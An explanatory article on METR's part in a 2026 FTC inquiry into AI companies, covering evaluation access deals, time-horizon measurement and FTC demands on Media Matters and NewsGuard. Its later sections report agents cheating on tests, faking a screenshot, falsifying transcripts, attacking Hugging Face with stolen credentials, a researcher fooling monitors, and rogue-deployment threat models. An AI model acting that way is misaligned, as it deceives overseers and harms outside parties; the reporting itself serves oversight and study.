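# METR in the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of AI companies

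## METR and the outside evaluation of AI models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and investigates cases in which they act against their developers' wishes. It has assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2023. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) named METR alongside the two companies, although it sells no AI product to consumers.

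### Origin, staff and money

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and on 4 December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit called METR, according to METR's *Updates*. Its founder, Beth Barnes, became head of research in April 2024. By 2026 its president was Chris Painter. METR published his written testimony to the US Senate on AI agent incidents on 30 September, the day of the FTC's confirmation. METR lists just over 30 technical and operations staff, apart from its leaders and a policy team.

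METR mainly studies loss of control, the possibility that developers will no longer be able to direct or stop the systems they build. Most of its work concerns AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with software tools over many steps, with little human direction. For example, a programmer might give an agent a faulty program and come back to a repaired one. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues in practice and what its developers or users intended. It need not involve anything like malice. An agent is misaligned if it tampers with an automatic test to get a passing mark when its developers wanted it to do the task.

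Donations pay for nearly all of this work. The donors that METR names include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some public money also comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which funds METR, and the European AI Office, which pays it for technical advice. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

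METR takes no payment from AI companies for assessing them, but it does accept free use of their models. It used roughly $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on another AI company's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Barnes, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, once said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, if they totaled less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by such employees or at their direction.

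Although METR refuses fees, it still depends on AI companies for access. Its researchers knew that their work on the Hugging Face report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. METR acknowledged in the report that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

### Nonprofit, commercial and government evaluators

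An independent evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. METR is a nonprofit evaluator. Irregular, a security company, sells testing to AI developers, so its customer may also be the company under test. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models with public money. These categories overlap, since the Institute funds METR and partners with it.

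Capelouto and Gold call METR a "watchdog", a word that suggests more power than METR has. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, or to be providing meaningful oversight. METR needs a company's consent to access its unreleased models or internal records, and the company must also agree to the terms on which METR can publish what it learns from them.

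### From agreement to publication

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the usual sequence. It began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then gave METR access to the finished model and to what METR calls a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before it acts or answers, and OpenAI supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR ran its tests and wrote up the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff then had to review and approve the text.

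The importance of that last step depends on what the company is allowed to do. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and reported that it changed no conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. When METR later evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could do more than check for confidential information. METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. The summary appeared in the system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with a model.

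Some agreements instead give the company a redaction right, which lets it remove non-public information from the evaluator's report before publication. Anthropic used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers cannot, however, check those conclusions against the evidence that was removed.

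Some assessments do not involve running a model. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy for the review.

### A worked example: the time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because scores on ordinary AI tests are hard to translate into real-world ability. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

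*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. METR hires contractors, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that can be scored automatically. To determine how long a task takes a human, it uses the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times for most tasks and estimates for the rest. Its researchers then turn the model into an agent by adding a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them, and tune the scaffold on a small practice set. In the main test, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task, for around a thousand runs in all. Automatic and manual checks flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

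METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of β. If β were 1, the agent would have a 20% chance at a task four times as long as its horizon. The curve is a summary, and individual tasks scatter widely around it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, yet of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

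With GPT-5.6 Sol the difficulty was cheating, which METR detected more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, for instance, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
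|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The first and last differ more than twentyfold on the same runs, so the result depends heavily on decisions about which runs involved cheating and how to treat them. Checking the published figure would require the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did.

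By then, there were other reasons for caution about long horizons. METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it disclosed in January that only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

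The trend is more robust than the individual figures. METR's original data showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another.

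In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an updated measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One new task was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

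### The companies METR has worked with and the material it holds

Anyone, including the FTC, can read METR's published work, but the non-public material behind it comes mostly from a few companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR evaluated without the developers' involvement. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and xAI has provided access and free tokens (the units of text companies use to measure model usage).

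In the widest of these exercises, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about whether the companies could keep their agents under control. According to METR's own description, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve which non-public evidence would be released. The private reports presumably contain some evidence that the public version lacks.

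The Hugging Face inquiry also produced a private report with more detail than the public one. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with the researchers. Their private report to the company included over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty. The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises, so METR may not have kept copies of the transcripts.

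METR guards the information it does hold fairly closely. In February 2026 METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which covers what unreleased models can do, when METR will test them and which company made them. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Under the policy, staff should also avoid confirming, even in ordinary conversation, that METR has no access to a model, because a listener who hears enough such denials can work out which models METR can access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed that they reached no sensitive information.

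## What the FTC can demand from a nonprofit, and the cases of Media Matters and NewsGuard

METR's confidentiality policy binds its staff but does not limit what a federal agency can order METR to produce. The FTC Act gives the FTC separate powers to sue organisations and to demand information from them. The power to demand information is much broader and covers nonprofits that the FTC probably could not sue.

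### Whom the FTC can sue and whom it can question

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. An act is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Careless storage of customers' data might meet this test, because customers cannot inspect a company's servers. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. For example, it would be deceptive for an AI company to promise to delete users' conversations and then keep them. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

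Section 5 separately forbids unfair methods of competition, such as some agreements between rivals. The FTC based its demands to Media Matters and NewsGuard on that rule, whereas its 2026 AI investigation reportedly concerns unfair or deceptive acts.

The FTC can enforce Section 5 against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". Section 4 defines a corporation as a company that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members", which leaves out many charities. The Supreme Court interpreted this definition in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association was a nonprofit, and about three-quarters of California's practising dentists belonged to it. The FTC had objected to its restrictions on how members advertised prices and quality. All nine justices agreed that the FTC had jurisdiction, because the association gave substantial economic benefits to members who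 were in business for profit. It helped them get insurance and financing on good terms, and it lobbied, litigated and ran publicity campaigns for them. The justices split five to four on whether the FTC had properly analysed the advertising restrictions. The Court expressly left open whether the FTC can proceed against a nonprofit that has no such members but runs a surplus, engages in significant commerce or competes with for-profit companies.

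Nonprofit status therefore doesn't guarantee protection. On 17 June 2026 the FTC (2026) and four states sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) under Section 5. WPATH replied that the agency had no jurisdiction over it or its "noncommercial speech", according to Axios' *FTC sues medical group over trans care statements* (2026). WPATH is an association of health professionals, so it resembles the dentists' association much more closely than METR does, which is a research group funded by donations.

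Section 20 has no comparable limit. It lets the FTC issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a formal order for documents, written answers or testimony that the press often calls a subpoena. The FTC can send one to any "person" that it has reason to believe may hold information relevant to a suspected violation, and the definition of a person includes any "association, or other legal entity". In July 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson applied this definition to Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors what it considers conservative misinformation in the media. He wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC could send Media Matters a CID whether or not it could sue the group. The FTC had taken the same position with a leukaemia charity in 2023. The reasoning is that an organisation the FTC cannot sue may hold evidence about one that it can. For example,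 a charity may have records of the commercial fundraisers who make calls on its behalf.

A nonprofit can therefore be a recipient (anyone to whom the FTC sends a demand) without being a target (anyone whose own conduct is under investigation) or even a possible defendant. But a recipient may have trouble finding out whether it is also a target or a possible defendant. Ferguson found no requirement that the FTC name Media Matters in its description of the investigation or explain how the suspected conduct related to the organization. He also noted that the FTC did not concede that it lacked the power to sue.

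### From the commissioners' resolution to a court order

A CID starts with a resolution in which the commissioners authorise compulsory demands on a subject, which can be very broad. The Media Matters demand, for example, relied on a July 2022 resolution covering collusion or coordination "in any way with any other market participant". A commissioner then signs the demand, which must state the nature of the suspected conduct and the law it may violate.

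Next, the recipient has to meet FTC staff and try to settle its objections. Media Matters had 14 days to do so. Staff can extend deadlines and narrow the questions, and these meetings can matter more than any later ruling. In January 2026, staff accepted that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had answered 26 of the 31 requests, and they narrowed four of the other five, as Ferguson wrote in a second *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that March.

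A recipient that still objects can file a petition to quash, which asks the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. It normally has 20 days from receiving the CID, though staff can allow more. The FTC's own commissioners then have 40 days to rule. They expect evidence as well as argument. Ferguson rejected Media Matters' complaint about the burden of complying partly because the group had supplied no affidavit and no estimate of the staff time required. A drawback of petitioning is that the FTC puts both the petition and its ruling on the public record, usually with the demand attached.

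If the petition fails, the recipient can still refuse to comply. A CID is not self-executing, so refusal carries no penalty until a federal court orders compliance at the FTC's request. Disobeying that order risks punishment for contempt. But the court's test is lenient towards the agency. *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) requires only that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand be reasonably definite and the information be reasonably relevant. A heavy workload does not defeat a CID unless it threatens to seriously disrupt the recipient's normal operations.

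Under Section 6(b), the FTC can also order companies to file written reports about their business, usually for a study of a whole industry, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers, how they made money from users' engagement and what they did with personal information. The FTC can publish general findings from such a study and use what it learns to open an investigation. Unlike a CID, a 6(b) order cannot compel oral testimony. Section 6(b) uses the Act's ordinary term "corporations", so the Section 4 limit on nonprofits probably applies to it. A CID is the more natural choice for questioning a nonprofit about someone else's suspected violation.

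Section 21 protects what a recipient hands over in response to a CID. A custodian at the FTC keeps the material, people outside the agency generally cannot examine it without the recipient's consent, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. Section 6(f) also bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FTC is therefore unlikely to simply publish a recipient's documents, but it has broad powers to share them. It can give confidential material to Congress or its committees, although it must tell the owner about the request. It can share material with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement, and with some foreign agencies on stricter conditions. It can also use the material in its own cases, where the recipient may have to ask a judge to keep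 it sealed.

### The suspected advertising boycott

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent CIDs to Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit that rates news sites for disinformation risk. All three judge what other people publish, so they are the closest precedents for a demand to an organisation that judges other people's AI models.

Under US competition law, an advertiser acting alone may avoid a website for almost any reason, including its politics. But if competing advertisers or their agencies agree to avoid it together, their boycott may be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. The FTC suspected that advertisers and agencies had organised such a boycott by agreeing to use shared lists of publishers that were not "brand safe", meaning that an advert beside their content might embarrass the advertiser. If so, the organisations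 that compiled or promoted the lists might hold evidence of the agreement, even if they had not joined it. Ferguson counted 17 outstanding CIDs in the investigation, sent to advertising agencies, trade associations, rating organisations and advocacy groups.

The FTC also acted on this theory against the advertising industry. In a June 2025 complaint about the merger of two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, it alleged that major advertisers had discussed certain websites and declined to advertise on them, apparently in coordination through industry associations. It allowed the merger on condition that the new company would not make agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political views. In April 2026 three more groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted essentially the same terms. These settlements make it hard to dismiss the boycott theory as a pretext for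 questioning critics, but they also meant that the FTC did not have to prove it at trial.

An investigation can be real and still include a retaliatory demand, which is roughly what the recipients alleged. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government. To establish retaliation under it, a claimant must show that they engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action. The disputes over Media Matters and NewsGuard were mainly about causation.

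### Media Matters

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that companies' adverts appeared next to antisemitic posts on X, the social media platform owned by Elon Musk. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations, but federal courts blocked both states' demands as likely retaliation.

The FTC's demand to Media Matters was sixteen pages long and covered twenty categories of information, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The FTC asked for the documents that Media Matters had exchanged with X in litigation over advertising boycotts, its methods for evaluating news sources, and its budgets and financial statements. It also asked for Media Matters' studies of social media advertising and the data and code needed to replicate them.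 Another request covered all documents about thirteen other organisations that track or rate websites, and all communications with anyone connected to them.

Media Matters petitioned the FTC to quash the whole demand on 18 June 2025, a few hours after its third formal meeting with staff. Besides citing its nonprofit status, it argued that the FTC had not explained what it was investigating, that the demand violated the First Amendment, and that the questions were too broad and vague. On 7 July the FTC added a description of the suspected boycott. Ferguson rejected every objection on 25 July and ordered Media Matters to comply by 27 August. He held that the 2022 resolution had given enough notice even without the new description. He doubted that the First Amendment gives journalists a privilege to withhold information from investigators, and wrote that even if it does, Media Matters had not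 shown that it gathered the requested material in order to publish it as news.

Media Matters had sued on 23 June, before this ruling, and on 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the FTC from enforcing the demand. She found that Media Matters was likely to show that the FTC would not have issued the demand without a retaliatory motive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC appealed and asked for the injunction to be suspended in the meantime, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 23 October by two votes to one.

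A recipient must usually wait for the FTC to seek enforcement before it can argue its case in court. The majority made an exception because Media Matters had given evidence that the pending demand was already harming its speech, and the FTC might never go to court at all. On motive, the majority relied on several circumstances:

- The demand came after almost two years of lawsuits and state investigations over the same article.
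- The FTC asked about editorial methods and at first gave no explanation of the suspected violation, although the law required one. It attached only a generic resolution, which it had passed 16 months before the article appeared.
- While seeking the chairmanship, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and to investigate advertiser boycotts.
- He then hired three senior staff who had publicly attacked Media Matters. One had called it "scum of the earth".

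Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, thought that Ferguson had announced an enforcement priority and then pursued it. The article did not mention the FTC, Media Matters had published it a year and a half before the demand, and the record contained no earlier statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker. Sixteen other organisations had also received demands. The majority replied that the FTC had not shown those demands to be as sweeping as the one to Media Matters. The dissent may have been right on this point, if length is a guide, because the FTC sent 29 requests to the Global Disinformation Index and 31 to NewsGuard. But those two organisations also accused the FTC of retaliation, so the comparison does not settle much. The majority called its finding of retaliation tentative and the facts apparently unique. It added that the FTC might still win by showing that it would have issued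 the demand anyway, an argument the agency had not made.

Media Matters described the harm from the FTC's demand in sworn statements. Some partners had stopped communicating with it, and fewer groups were inviting it to join campaigns. Any article that mentioned the FTC meant extra work for its editors, and it had refrained from reporting on the speech restrictions in the Omnicom merger. It was also struggling to keep staff and doing less research. The FTC called these harms self-inflicted but did not, at that stage, dispute that they existed. Media Matters had already laid off employees in 2024, a year before the FTC's demand, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) links those layoffs to the strain of Musk's campaign.

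The appeals court heard the full appeal on 13 April 2026 but never decided it. The FTC withdrew the demand three days later and then moved to dismiss its own appeal. The agency said that its settlement with the three advertising groups had made compliance unnecessary (MLex, *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit*, 2026). Media Matters said that the FTC was trying to escape a defeat, and at first opposed the dismissal. Around the same time, the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre in another case. Media Matters argued that this ruling confirmed a court's power to block an FTC demand before the agency tries to enforce it (Dreid, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, 2026).

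The two sides settled, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May (ACLU of D.C., *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Media Matters (2026) announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a substantially similar CID and had stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. The group called the outcome a roadmap for other nonprofits. They can copy its approach of suing early and documenting the harm, but no appeals court reached a final decision on whether the demand was lawful, and few recipients will have a comparable record of hostile statements and earlier injunctions.

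### NewsGuard

NewsGuard is a for-profit company that sells its ratings to subscribers and to advertisers that want to avoid unreliable sites. Unlike Media Matters, it cooperated for months. By January 2026 it had met FTC staff ten times and produced 41,183 pages of documents. Staff still wanted, among other things, the identities of some customers, communications with them and internal correspondence about the rating method. On 16 January NewsGuard filed its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), arguing that the whole demand was retaliation for its journalism and that the requests were unconstitutionally broad.

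NewsGuard's evidence of hostility was in one respect more direct than Media Matters'. In November 2024, before he became chairman, Ferguson accused NewsGuard by name of having "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly illegally, to censor conservative and independent media. The next month he wrote that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard replied that it rated Fox News higher than MSNBC, and that even biased ratings would be protected speech. It also pointed to the final Omnicom order, from September 2025, which restricted Omnicom's use of services that judge the truth of news reporting or adherence to journalistic standards. The FTC had revised the order after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard rating, complained that the draft did not cover NewsGuard.

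Ferguson himself wrote the ruling that rejected the petition in March 2026. He questioned whether a retaliatory investigation can violate the First Amendment, and noted that one appeals court had held that it cannot. He wrote that his earlier statements described possible antitrust violations that congressional investigators had also reported. He added that NewsGuard had not identified any particular speech that prompted the demand, and that organisations that had published nothing similar had also received demands. He considered 31 requests normal for the FTC, which had once sent 43 to the health insurer Cigna. He also argued that the Omnicom order could not have caused the demand, because the FTC had issued the demand earlier. This is correct, but it does not fully answer NewsGuard's argument, which treated the order as later evidence of the same motive.

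The main documented cost was legal. NewsGuard calculated that complying had cost more than 28% of its revenue from brand-safety services since the demand arrived. Those services are only one part of its business. Ferguson answered that every CID costs money and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published. The second point matters because Media Matters had won its injunction partly by showing how the demand had altered its work.

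NewsGuard (2026) had sued on 6 February, alleging that the FTC had designed the demand to "burden and bleed" it. The FTC also withdrew this demand on 16 April, telling the court that its settlement with the advertising groups "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard", according to The Washington Times (2026). The settlement made matters worse for NewsGuard, because three more potential customers had agreed not to direct advertising on the basis of judgements like NewsGuard's unless an advertiser explicitly asked. Judge Dabney Friedrich still refused a preliminary injunction, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. She left NewsGuard free to ask again, but it appealed at once. Judges on the D.C. Circuit questioned its lawyer about the harm it had suffered, apparently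 in early October 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They appear not to have ruled by early December.

On the same day, the FTC dropped its demand to the Global Disinformation Index, which reported the heaviest losses. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the group claimed in its lawsuit that its staff had shrunk from 22 to four, its funding had dropped by about $1 million, and it had largely halted its US operations. But it counted those losses from November 2024, when Ferguson publicly accused it of leading boycotts. The FTC sent the demand six months later, so the demand cannot account for all of the losses.

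## What METR reported about AI agents from May to August 2026

The FTC's demands to Media Matters and NewsGuard concerned their published judgements about other organisations. In the five months before the FTC confirmed its AI investigation, METR published two long reports on how AI companies' agents behave. The May report covered agents inside four large developers, and the August report covered the Hugging Face incident.

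### The Frontier Risk Report

AI companies use their own models internally, often before the public sees them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that operates on its own and that people at the company have not authorised or do not know about. For instance, a coding agent might use the company's computers to run copies of itself that no employee had requested. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving.

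METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. On means, its *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived people or both. METR took them from public documents such as system cards, companies' private reports to METR, and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection). One agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was finished, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already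 misbehaving*. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so the result would not look implausibly precise.

The list of 44 cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from. The count also depends on the companies, since one that watches its agents closely and tells METR what it finds will add more incidents than one that does neither.

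The report's other widely quoted figure, 16%, comes from METR's tests. On the hardest tasks, at least 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating. This percentage excludes failed runs. If an agent attempts a hard task 100 times, solves it honestly 21 times and passes four times by cheating, then cheating accounts for 4% of its runs but 16% of its apparent successes. The percentage can therefore rise as tasks get harder just because honest successes become rarer. It is a minimum because METR can count only the cheating it detects, and the rate in companies' everyday work might be quite different.

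On opportunity, METR thought monitoring was likely to work, because the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat, presumably because a model, unlike the researcher, has to plan in a chain of thought that the monitors can read.

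Overall, METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

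This argument is probably weakest on motive. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. It had seen agents cheat to finish tasks, or to appear to have finished them. A reader can accept all 44 incidents and still find the conclusion too strong if they doubt that this kind of cheating will grow into anything more ambitious.

METR was fairly open about what it had conceded to the companies. A reader commenting on its post concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw without this being disclosed before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also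 redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR flagged this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR called the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far in its progress report to supporters, but wrote in the risk report that it was not designed to provide robust accountability. Both statements may well be true, given how much control companies had over earlier assessments.

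### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which ExploitGym's developers did not intend.

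From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that could not solve its exercise left a message asking for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. On 10 July, one of them found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and the next day hundreds joined an attack that eventually reached private databases and code. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

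Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

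### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. The three agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that a sample chosen this way tends to overstate how many agents attacked, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, from agents that had used the main message board. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for gaps, the investigators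 picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

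The analysis agents could also be too charitable. When one of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, the first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which Semafor pointed out was the attacking agents' own message board. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected one. With six days, METR had little alternative to using these agents, and it checked passages by hand, but its findings about what the attacking agents intended deserve more caution than its counts of messages.

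### What the investigators found

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. METR studied only agents that had found the board, so its findings do not describe how the others behaved. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

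Roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their flags. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and their chains of thought showed that they expected the scorer to disqualify any flag obtained by an unintended route. OpenAI had not set up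 this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

The same expectation explains why agents tampered with their own records. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those examined, contained at least one false entry, where the recorded command or result differed from what had really happened. All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, and more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying transcripts was always about the scorer and never about people. The effect on human investigators was still much the same, because METR was using those transcripts as evidence.

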